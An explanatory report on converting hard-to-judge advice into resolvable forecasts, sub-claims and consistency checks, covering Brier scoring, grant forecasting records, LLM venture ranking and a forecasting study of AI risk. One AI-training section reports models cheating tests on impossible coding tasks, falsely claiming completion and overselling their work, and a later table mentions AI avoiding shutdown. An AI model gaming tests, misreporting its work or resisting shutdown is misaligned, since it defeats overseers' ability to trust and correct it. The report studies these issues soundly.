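# Turning Hard-to-Judge Questions into Checkable Predictions and Claims

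## Why some judgments are hard to check, and three ways to make them checkable

Strategic advice, research proposals and long arguments have no answer key. A reader usually has to judge the work as a whole, and doing that well can take about as much skill as producing it. Grant-makers, forecasters and AI researchers have tried replacing this overall judgment with things that someone can check, such as predictions with a deadline, single factual claims, or tests of whether several answers agree. In this report, a conversion is a replacement of this kind, and the remainder is the part of the original judgment that the conversion leaves unchecked.

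Much of the current interest in conversions comes from AI research. Developers train AI systems by scoring their outputs, and they rely on people to notice bad ones. Scoring outputs and noticing bad ones are both harder when people are poor judges of the work, and harder still when the system becomes better at the work than they are.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and unreliable judges

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, which means someone can verify the result and experts reliably agree on the right answer. For a fuzzy task, it is hard to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree about a given output.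 The paper's examples of fuzzy tasks are identifying the objects in a picture and deciding what a research paper implies.

Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though writing down the rule for recognising one is very hard. The lack of a clear rule is no great obstacle on its own, because a developer can collect human answers and train on them. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li used this approach to create ImageNet, a picture database released in 2009. According to The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?*, Li paid online workers for millions of small judgments, aiming for 1,000 photographs in every category of object, and neural networks trained on the result transformed image recognition.

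Human judgment is systematically flawed on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A developer can reduce random errors by asking more judges and averaging their answers, but if the judges all lean the same way, say by trusting confident prose, ten more will repeat the mistake and make it look better supported. Deciding what a body of experiments implies may well be a task of this kind.

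The paper's evidence that such tasks are common in research is historical. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, and abandoned it only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. One famous mistake doesn't show how common such errors are, and physics recovered from this one, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. They credit the recovery to iteration, in which physicists built on hypotheses, found that some failed, and revised them, but they add that this works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. How much a flawed judgment matters therefore depends on how soon and how safely it will be corrected.

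How hard a task is to check depends on who is checking it and how good the attempts are. A specialist may easily grade a job that nobody else can. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving one research-reproduction task to 12 language models spanning three years. The earliest models' attempts were so far from correct that there would have been nothing to grade, and an observer at the time might have concluded that the task itself was uncheckable.

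### Expensive, slow, unsafe, or without a standard

According to *Benchmarking Real Work*, a task can be fuzzy because its goal is unclear or because it is hard to tell whether a clear goal was reached. It helps to divide the cases with a clear goal further, because different obstacles need different remedies.

Some judgments are hard to check only because checking takes a lot of work. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and that following someone else's data-processing program can be as much work as writing one's own. In these cases it is clear what a correct answer would be, so money and preparation both help. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to grade, and a good set of test cases spares a reviewer from reading the code line by line.

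Other checks are slow, and money helps much less with these. Wei's example is a novel diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), which is quick to propose but takes years to test. Some scientific checks take far longer. If the Earth moves around the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, an effect called stellar parallax. Ancient Athenians dismissed Aristarchus's heliocentric theory because it implied such a shift. Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel first measured one in 1838, as Dwarkesh Patel recalls in *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*.

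A check can also be unsafe. Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, uses the example of a drug. Giving it to patients is the most informative test, but it reveals a failure only after a patient has died. Griffin's main concern is AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Nobody can responsibly release a misaligned superintelligence and correct its training after it causes a catastrophe. This also rules out the kind of error correction that led physicists to abandon the aether.

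Finally, people may have no agreed standard. Suppose one project would help a few people a great deal and another would help many people slightly. Two advisers can agree on every fact, see the same results after twenty years, and still disagree about which project was better. More observations would not settle their disagreement, because they value the same results differently.

Real decisions often combine several of these difficulties, and the problem seems to get worse as the stakes rise. *Easy To Hard Discipline Academic Careers Paths* observes that higher-level, more important decisions within organisations are harder to judge. Employers usually respond by testing people on work that is easier to judge and gradually promoting those who succeed, in the hope that the skill carries over.

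### What this means for training and supervising AI

Reinforcement learning, the method behind much recent progress in AI, lets a system try many solutions and strengthens whatever scores well, so it needs a way to score them. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result correlates tightly with real quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Wei concludes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and calls this the "verifier's law".

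As evidence, Wei notes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI systems have solved most of the benchmarks people proposed. This argument is a little circular because, as Wei also says, a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. But The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* gives other support for the general pattern. It reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made the same connection in 2026, saying that gains have been larger and easier to measure in programming and mathematics than in writing or consulting, where developers have no clear metric to optimise.

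Developers who lack a clean metric can use human approval instead. This works for pictures of buses, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that on hard-to-supervise tasks, training for approval makes the work look correct to its judges, so the remaining errors are the ones the judges are least likely to catch. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), describes AI systems that oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues also cite figures that developers published in April 2026. On coding tasks with no possible solution, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29% of samples that it had finished. People caught these cases, so the figures show a tendency but don't measure how many errors go unnoticed.

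Judgments become harder to check as AI systems overtake the people who supervise them. When a person can read a transcript and see what is wrong with it, their verdict serves as ground truth (a known right answer). *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* attributes the difficulty of overseeing a system smarter than oneself to the lack of such ground truth. This lack also makes oversight methods hard to test. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike calls for real-world test tasks that people cannot judge unaided but that have a known answer. Few tasks meet all three conditions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest substituting tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert cannot, or research problems that people solved after the AI system's training data ended.

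In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith sorts research fields by the question their evaluators ask. In "number-go-up" work, which includes much of the research on making AI more capable, they ask whether a metric improved. Normal science is harder to evaluate, and conceptual research is the hardest.

### Proxies

When people cannot check what they want to know, they can check a proxy, a quantity that stands in for it. Griffin describes a trade-off between safety and directness in choosing a proxy, using the example of a developer who wants to make an AI economically productive. The developer could score the AI on the value of a pretend trading account, a real trading account, or a whole company that it runs. Each step brings the score closer to the developer's aim but raises the financial and legal risk.

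A proxy can closely resemble the real task and still fail to measure skill at it. Suppose the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether an AI system is honest. Bowkis and colleagues consider training an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests instead. If those tests measure honesty badly, the AI could predict their results perfectly and still have learned little about honesty.

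A starker case comes from astronomy, where predictive accuracy was a poor guide to which theory deserved further work, though it sounds like an excellent proxy for a theory's quality. In 1543, Copernicus's Sun-centred model, with its circular orbits, predicted the positions of the planets less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one, which astronomers had been correcting for centuries. Patel adds that Copernicus's model was not simpler either. A judge who scored the two models on accuracy alone would have picked the wrong one, even though the check was a sound measure of accuracy.

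### One recommendation and two forecasts

To illustrate the conversions, suppose a foundation can fund one of two projects, each costing $500,000. Project A would develop a cheap handheld sensor for arsenic in drinking wells. Project B would pay for laboratory tests of 10,000 wells. An adviser, either a person or an AI system, writes: "Fund project A rather than B. The sensor works, it will make testing far cheaper, and somebody else will pay for B."

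The foundation's director cannot tell whether this is good advice. One thing the director can do is ask for resolvable forecasts. A resolvable forecast gives a probability to an event whose wording, deadline and source of truth are all fixed in advance. The adviser offers two:

- If the foundation funds A, an independent laboratory will publish, by 31 December 2028, a trial on at least 200 wells in which the sensor correctly sorts 95% or more into those above and those below 10 micrograms of arsenic per litre. Source: the published trial. Probability: 70%.
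- If the foundation funds A, another funder will commit at least $300,000 to B by 31 December 2027. Source: that funder's public register of grants. Probability: 80%.

Both are conditional forecasts, meaning they give the probability of one event assuming another happens. If the foundation funds B after all, neither can be scored. They are mainly useful when the outcome of interest is slow to appear. It may take decades to learn how many people the sensor protects, while the trial result arrives in two years.

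The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The documentation of the software package scores, under *Brier Score*, gives the formula for one forecast as (x − y)², with x the forecast and y the outcome. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible result. Suppose the sensor passes its trial but nobody else pays for B. The adviser scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on the trial and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 on the funding, for a mean of 0.365. Someone who had answered 50% to both questions would have scored 0.25, which is better. (Some writers also count the probability of the event not happening as a forecast and add its squared error, as *The Brier Score* (2023) does. That doubles every number, so scores from different sources may not be comparable.)

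To see why the Brier score squares the gap, suppose the adviser believes that the sensor has a 70% chance but considers stating some other figure. The table gives the average penalty the adviser should expect, given that belief, under the Brier score and under a score that uses the unsquared gap.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
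| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The adviser does best by claiming certainty under the plain gap, which *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists as the absolute loss, but by stating 70% under the Brier score. Whatever a forecaster believes, stating that belief gives the best expected Brier score. If the forecaster believes the probability is p and states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the term (q − p)², which is smallest, at zero, when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2004) note that such scores encourage forecasters to make careful assessments and to be honest. This incentive assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score. An adviser who wants A to win the money may accept a worse expected score and state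 95%.

The same formula gives a quick test of overconfidence. Forecasters who believe their own numbers expect to score p(1 − p) on each question, and *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* proposes comparing that with their actual score. The adviser expected 0.21 on the trial and 0.16 on the funding, a mean of 0.185, but actually averaged about twice that. This could easily be bad luck on two questions, but the same gap over two hundred would mean that the adviser was poorly calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability occur.

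A forecaster can be well calibrated without having insight into individual cases. If half of all such sensors pass their trials, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, but doesn't help anyone choose between sensors. A forecaster who sorts them into one group with a 90% chance of passing and another with a 10% chance, and is right about both rates, scores 0.09.

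### Sub-claims and consistency tests

The director need not wait for 2028 to check anything. The advice rests on statements about the present, and an assistant can take them out and check them separately. Three sub-claims lie behind it:

- In a pilot study, the sensor and a laboratory agreed on 46 of 50 water samples.
- A laboratory test costs $40 per well in the districts where the foundation works.
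- No other team is within a year of producing a sensor at the same price.

This conversion mainly helps with judgments that take a lot of work to check, because several people can share the work and each needs to know only a little. A checker can settle the claim about the samples from the pilot report and the claim about cost from a price list. The claim about rival teams is still fuzzy, because someone has to decide which teams count as rivals and guess how far along they are. Bowkis and colleagues expect that dividing up fuzzy research tasks will often leave smaller fuzzy tasks like this one, but they still think the division is useful as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole. Whoever combines the pieces must also allow for errors the claims share, which could arise if the project's own team supplied all the figures.

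Neither forecasts nor sub-claims help with a question whose answer nobody will ever observe, such as whether A would lead to more tested wells than B. The foundation will fund only one of them. But the director can still examine the adviser's answers for signs of trouble:

- In one conversation, ask for the probability that A would lead to more tested wells by 2030 than B would. In a separate conversation, ask for the probability that B would lead to at least as many as A. The answers should add up to 100%.
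- Present the proposals again in reverse order, with the labels A and B exchanged. The adviser should still recommend the sensor.

Comparing the probabilities is a consistency check: it tests whether answers to logically related questions fit together. If the adviser says 65% and then 55%, the total is 120%, so at least one answer is wrong, though the director does not learn which. Reordering is a robustness check: it tests whether an answer survives a change that should not matter. Neither check requires a known right answer, so both are attractive for supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor. But both are also easy to pass for bad reasons. For example, an adviser who recommends whichever project involves a gadget will pass the robustness check, because they will recommend the sensor in any order.

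Even if the sensor passes its trial, another funder pays for B, all the sub-claims are true, and the adviser's answers agree, the foundation still does not know that A was the better choice. It has not learned what would have happened had it funded B. Nothing it checked helps it weigh a device that might one day serve millions of wells against 10,000 families who would learn within a year whether their water is safe. The villagers may not trust handheld sensors and so may not act on the readings, but nobody thought to turn that possibility into a forecast or a claim. There may also have been a project C, better than both, that a person with good judgment would have looked for.

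To interpret a good result on the checks for any conversion, readers need to know exactly what people checked, how closely that tracks the question they wanted answered, and what someone still has to judge. For the forecast about the trial, people check whether a sensor sorts at least 200 wells correctly. That tracks the sensor's technical promise fairly well but its effect on health only loosely, and someone still has to judge nearly everything about B.

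## Forecasts attached to recommendations: grants and new ventures

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has collected thousands of forecasts. Its staff investigate possible grants and recommend them in internal write-ups. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes an optional part of the write-up in which the investigator assigns probabilities to stated outcomes. Coefficient Giving reports that it still uses forecasting internally.

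### Thousands of forecasts at one funder

The form suggests that investigators scan their own write-up for expectations or worries that they could turn into predictions. For each one they enter a probability, an outcome and a date. If the funder approves the grant, the predictions go into a database. The investigator marks each prediction true, false or not assessed when the grant comes up for renewal or, if nobody proposes a renewal, when the prediction's date passes. A dashboard then shows investigators how often events to which they gave a particular probability, such as 70%, have happened.

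Many of the predictions are about simple milestones. For example, one investigator gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by the start of 2018. Other predictions are about what someone will think later, such as an 80% chance that the funder will want to renew the grant, or a 75% chance that a trusted expert will think the work "very good" after two years. Predictions about opinions come closer to what the funder cares about, but only because they rely on the fuzzy judgment that forecasts are meant to replace.

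By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 forecasts, of which 1,345 had come due. Investigators had marked 382 true and 361 false. They had set aside another 115, for reasons such as vague wording or an unmet condition, and had not yet dealt with the remaining 487.

The mean Brier score on the 743 marked forecasts was 0.217, against 0.25 for answering 50% every time. To show where this modest advantage came from, Prieto splits the score into three parts:

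Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + b(1 − b)

Here b is the share of predicted events that happened. Miscalibration is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the rates at which events given those probabilities happened. Resolution is the mean squared distance of those rates from b, so it is high when a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. For Open Philanthropy b was 51%, which makes the last term 0.250. Prieto puts resolution at 0.037, out of a possible 0.25, which leaves only about 0.004 for miscalibration. The staff's probabilities were therefore well calibrated but did little to separate likely events from unlikely ones. Prieto's explanation is that investigators produced most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes.

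| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

The clear exception to good calibration is the top band, where only five of eight near-certain events happened. If each event had really had a 95% chance, five or fewer would happen less than 1% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation unless the failures shared a cause. GiveWell, which recommends charities on their estimated cost-effectiveness, found milder overconfidence in 198 resolved forecasts about its own grants. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports that events GiveWell's researchers thought unlikely happened slightly more often than forecast, and events they thought likely happened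 slightly less often.

Prieto acknowledges several limitations. The person who wrote a prediction usually also judged whether it had come true, and could have read an ambiguous result in their own favour without noticing. The 487 overdue forecasts are not a random sample, because they mostly belong to grants that may be renewed. Prieto also formed every hypothesis after looking at the data.

Open Philanthropy's longer-range forecasts were about as accurate as its short-range ones, even though the distant future should be harder to predict. About three quarters of the forecasts looked less than three years ahead. Prieto suspects that investigators attempted a long-range forecast only when the question looked manageable. Results from two other forecasting projects fit this explanation. Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened in the Good Judgment Project, a research tournament whose organisers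 chose the questions, but longer-range forecasts scored better on PredictionBook, a website where users choose their own.

### Choosing easy questions

An adviser who picks the questions can improve their average score by adding easy ones. The sensor's adviser averaged 0.365 on two forecasts, one about the trial and one about the funding. Suppose the adviser had added eight more forecasts, each at 98%, such as that the project would still have an office in a year. If all eight come true, each scores 0.0004 and the mean over ten forecasts drops to 0.073, but the director has learned nothing more about the sensor.

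Forecasters can improve their average score by skipping hard questions as well as by adding easy ones. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves that skipping can help even a forecaster who knows the exact probability. An honest forecaster's expected score, p(1 − p), is highest, meaning worst, when p is 50%. A forecaster with an average of 0.16, which is 0.2 × 0.8, should therefore expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. A funder probably needs the most help with those questions.

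Open Philanthropy's investigators don't seem to have padded their records much with easy forecasts, since only 52 of the 743 gave a probability of 10% or less, or of more than 90%. The incentive to pad is stronger when a person's pay or an AI system's training depends on the score.

The obvious remedy is to have someone else write the questions, and preferably score the answers too, but an outsider may not know which outcomes matter. Prieto says the funder's predictions are so detailed that the investigator who made them usually has to score them.

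Another remedy is to compare each forecast's score with that of a standard forecast. If 98% of funded projects still have an office after a year, a forecaster who states the base rate also scores 0.0004 when the office survives, so the adviser's padding earns no credit. When many people answer the same question, their scores can serve as the standard. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) takes each forecast's Brier score, subtracts the mean score on that question and divides by the standard deviation. ForecastBench, a public benchmark for AI forecasters, adjusts scores for each question's estimated difficulty, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains.

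Relative scores can still reward skipping questions if the platform averages them. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows that it won't happen. She can beat the crowd by at most 0.05², or 0.0025, and if her usual margin is larger, answering lowers her average. Sempere and Lawsen note that summing the margins removes this problem, but then forecasters can gain by copying the crowd on every question they know nothing about. Grants pose a more basic problem, because nobody has a crowd forecast, or much of a base rate, for whether a particular charity will hire a second analyst by March. GiveWell has started to fill this gap by posting some of its forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, where outsiders can add their own.

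A funder can also ask the same questions about every recommendation, such as whether the project will meet its main milestone on time and whether it will stay within budget. This stops advisers from padding their records with trivial forecasts, but they can still recommend projects whose outcomes are easy to predict. If a well-run charity wants money to repeat last year's programme, every question is easy. A funder that rewards low Brier scores will then receive more recommendations like this, which is worse than padding because it changes where the money goes. To prevent this, the funder has to choose which projects advisers forecast as well as which questions they answer.

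### Ranking ventures before the results are in

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) fixed both problems in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*. They asked language models and people which of 30 live technology campaigns on Kickstarter, a website where the public pledges money towards new products, would raise the most. Every campaign had started after the models' training data ended. All the evaluators answered between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the campaigns were still open, so no model could have memorised the outcomes. The researchers deposited the answers in a public archive before the results came in.

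The models, managers and investors all received the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out the money raised so far. Each of 19 models compared every pair of the 30 ventures twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons. The researchers ranked the ventures by how many comparisons each won. They also recruited 346 managers online, gave each of them three pairs, and pooled the answers into one crowd ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all the ventures on paper while on camera, so that they could not consult an AI system.

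The table compares the rankings with the money the ventures eventually raised. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and random rankings average 0. The last column shows the money raised by an evaluator's five highest-ranked ventures, divided by the money raised by the five ventures that raised the most.

| Evaluator | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
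|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Crowd of managers | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random order | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The best model's lead over the crowd in rank correlation is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), since 30 ventures is a small sample. The models did nearly as well on a second set of 26 ventures, where Gemini 2.5 Pro reached about 0.63 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, about 0.69. The three investors were MBA students or recent graduates, and each manager saw only six of the ventures, so the tournament is a weak test of how the models compare with the best human investors.

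Money pledged is also a proxy, since a campaign can raise half a million dollars and then deliver a poor product or none. Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025), in *VCBench*, chose a target closer to what investors want, the success of a company's founders. They report that 1.9% of picks succeed across the market as a whole, and that leading venture-capital firms achieve 2.9 times that rate and the model DeepSeek-V3 more than six times. However, to score answers immediately, a benchmark must use founders whose outcomes are already known. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show how later information can leak into such tests, for example through misdated web pages or models trained on data from after their stated cutoff. Csaszar and colleagues avoided this leak by waiting for the results, which took only weeks on Kickstarter but can take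 many years for a company.

### Equal scores, unequal value

Suppose two advisers, Ines and Tom, each recommend ten projects costing $500,000 apiece, and each forecasts whether every project will meet its main milestone. Ines favours safe projects. She gives each an 80% chance, and eight succeed. Tom favours long shots. He gives each a 20% chance, and two succeed. Both are perfectly calibrated, and both have the same Brier score:

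(8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16

Suppose that each of Ines's successes brings $1 million in benefits and each of Tom's brings $50 million. The foundation spent $5 million on each adviser's projects and got $8 million in benefits from Ines's and $100 million from Tom's. If the benefits were swapped, the Brier scores would still be equal, because the formula doesn't include the value of a success.

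Averaging Brier scores can also hide skill at predicting the rare events such a funder depends on. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about events with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the others averages about 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate of the rare events but lowers the score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10, and so looks better.

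Something similar happened on Kickstarter, where the crowd of managers ordered the ventures little better than chance, but its top five picks raised far more money than the best investor's. Two products, a modular vacuum cleaner and a ring for controlling a computer, raised about $911,000 between them. That was 69% of the total for all 30 ventures and 78% of the money raised by the five most successful ones, so an evaluator's share depended almost entirely on ranking both products in the top five. The crowd ranked both there, while the best investor ranked only one. This shows that ordering the whole list well, which a rank correlation rewards, need not bring in the most money, though two ventures are too few to show that the crowd is good at spotting hits.

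### The result of the option not taken

As in the arsenic example, a funder doesn't know what the rejected project would have done with the same money, even after its milestone forecasts resolve. It also may not know whether its grant changed the outcome of the project it chose. According to an internal document that Prieto quotes, Open Philanthropy might never learn whether its grant caused a grantee's success, but it can hold staff accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts when better information is missing.

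GiveWell has tried forecasting value directly. When it funded chlorine dispensers for drinking water in January 2022, its researchers gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 their best estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness would be at least six to eight times that of giving people cash. In April 2023 they could not score the forecast because they had too little new data to update the estimate.

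Reviewing a grant years later works better, at least in some cases. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better Webinar Transcript* (2026) covers its 2020 funding of New Incentives, a charity that pays small sums to caregivers in northern Nigeria who bring children for routine vaccinations. The funding turned out to be about twice as cost-effective as GiveWell had first thought. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, researchers used the timing of births relative to local bed-net campaigns as a natural experiment, and GiveWell concluded that the campaigns had cut the risk of child death by about 25%. GiveWell had more difficulty assessing $13 million of grants for advising governments. Reviews like these estimate what a grant changed, which milestone forecasts don't, but they don't cover rejected projects, which would need their own study.

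The Kickstarter tournament has a result for every venture, including those an evaluator ranked last, but only because the evaluators funded nothing and all 30 campaigns ran regardless of their choices. A foundation could follow the applicants it rejected, but it would see how their projects performed only if they found money elsewhere, and those that did were probably stronger than the rest.

### Does accuracy identify good advisers?

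A defender of grant forecasts can accept all this but still see the forecasts as evidence about the adviser. People who predict milestones well presumably understand the projects, which should also help them choose.

Stock analysts provide a test because they both forecast companies' earnings, which can soon be checked against the companies' accounts, and recommend shares to buy or sell. In *Do accurate earnings forecasts facilitate superior investment recommendations?*, Loh and Mian (2006) sorted analysts into five groups by the accuracy of their earnings forecasts. The most accurate group's recommendations earned 1.27% a month more than the least accurate group's, or roughly 15% over a year.

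A funder choosing an adviser has only the adviser's past record to go on. Hall and Tacon (2010), in *Forecast accuracy and stock recommendations*, found that investors could not profit by following analysts who had forecast accurately in an earlier year. Accurate analysts tended to stay accurate, but not by enough to make their later recommendations profitable. One possible reason is that an analyst who happens to learn something important about a company will both forecast its earnings and recommend its shares well that year, without being any better the next.

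The comparison with grants is imperfect. Earnings directly affect share prices, whereas a charity can meet every milestone and do little good, so forecast accuracy should be a better guide to the quality of recommendations for shares than for grants. But a stock recommendation has to beat a market price that already reflects what other investors know. Grants have no such price, so an adviser's skill might show more clearly in grant recommendations.

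A poor forecasting record is easier to use than a good one. Had Tom given his ten long shots an 80% chance each, his Brier score would have been 0.52, far worse than guessing. The foundation would still have received its $100 million of benefits, but the director would have reason to think that Tom could not judge his projects' chances. His two successes would be weak evidence to the contrary. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* uses a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasts to argue that correctly predicting an extreme success can be a sign of poor judgment, plausibly because people who predict such successes recklessly also get more of them right. The director should therefore discount Tom's next 80% forecast. But Ines's record of eight successes out of ten, exactly as she forecast, doesn't show whether she passed over better projects.

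## A dispute about AI risk turned into short-term forecasts

Forecasts about a grant's milestones can usually be checked within a few years, but a funder that wants to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe this century may have to wait until 2100 to learn who judged that risk correctly. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to shorten the wait by finding possible events by 2030 that ought to change people's views about the risk through 2100.

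In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, meaning someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, so the institute had reason to think that discussion alone would not settle the matter.

### Eight weeks of discussion

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the follow-up, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would shift their views. It ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy,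 which also funded the study, recommended many of them.

Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy under $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four questions.

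The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% after 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20% after 31 hours. Even that drop had little to do with the sceptics. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited the way policymakers and the public had reacted to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the stalemate, because in a closing survey each group could list most of the other's arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summaries left out the argument at the top of the concerned group's own list, that humanity's survival would itself require many things to go right.

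### What a question is worth

To compare cruxes, the researchers needed to measure how informative each one was. Suppose Mara gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Call the catastrophe U, for the ultimate question, so P(U) = 0.10. She gives a 20% chance that some warning sign, Q, will appear by 2030, and says that if it does she will raise her probability of U to 20%. Her view if Q doesn't appear follows from these numbers, because her two possible future views, weighted by their chances, must average out to her present one:

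0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × P(U given not Q) = 0.10, so P(U given not Q) = 0.075

A simple measure of informativeness is how far Mara expects her probability to move, in either direction:

0.2 × (0.20 − 0.10) + 0.8 × (0.10 − 0.075) = 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04

The expected rise and the expected fall are always equal. If they weren't, Mara would know which way her opinion would move on average, and she should change it now. Dramatic but improbable events make poor cruxes by this measure. If Q had only a 1% chance of happening, Mara's expected shift would be just 0.018, even if Q made catastrophe certain.

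The institute uses a logarithmic version of the same idea, called value of information. It replaces each plain shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new probability p and the old probability q:

p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is how much Mara would expect her logarithmic score, another strictly proper score, to improve from switching from q to p if p were right. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore counts about a hundred times as much as a rise from 15% to 15.1%, which suits a study with many tiny forecasts. With natural logarithms, Mara's question has a value of 0.2 × 0.0444 + 0.8 × 0.0038, or about 0.012. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of 0.325, so Q gives her 3.7% of the maximum.

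The institute reports most of its results as percentages of this kind, which look smaller than they would on the plain measure. On the plain measure, learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would shift Mara's probability by 0.18 on average, and Q shifts it by 0.04, or 22% as much.

### The best questions they found

The table gives each group's median answers on six of the questions, all about events by 2030. Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't have to average out as Mara's numbers do.

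| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 23% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 20% | 6% / 32% |
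| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 17% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 19% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 10% | 20% / 24% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 25% |

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. The question about alignment researchers scored 2.4% of the maximum informativeness for the median concerned participant, and the question about superforecasters scored 1.2% for the median sceptic. Like the grant investigators' predictions about a trusted expert's opinion, these questions leave the fuzzy judgment to someone else.

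A question can be informative to both sides without bringing them together, so Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each answer would narrow the disagreement between every sceptic and every concerned participant, a total of 121 pairs. The best question by this measure was the one about evaluators, which named METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Even this question would do little to narrow the disagreement between one typical pair, given the aliases Blake and Yael.

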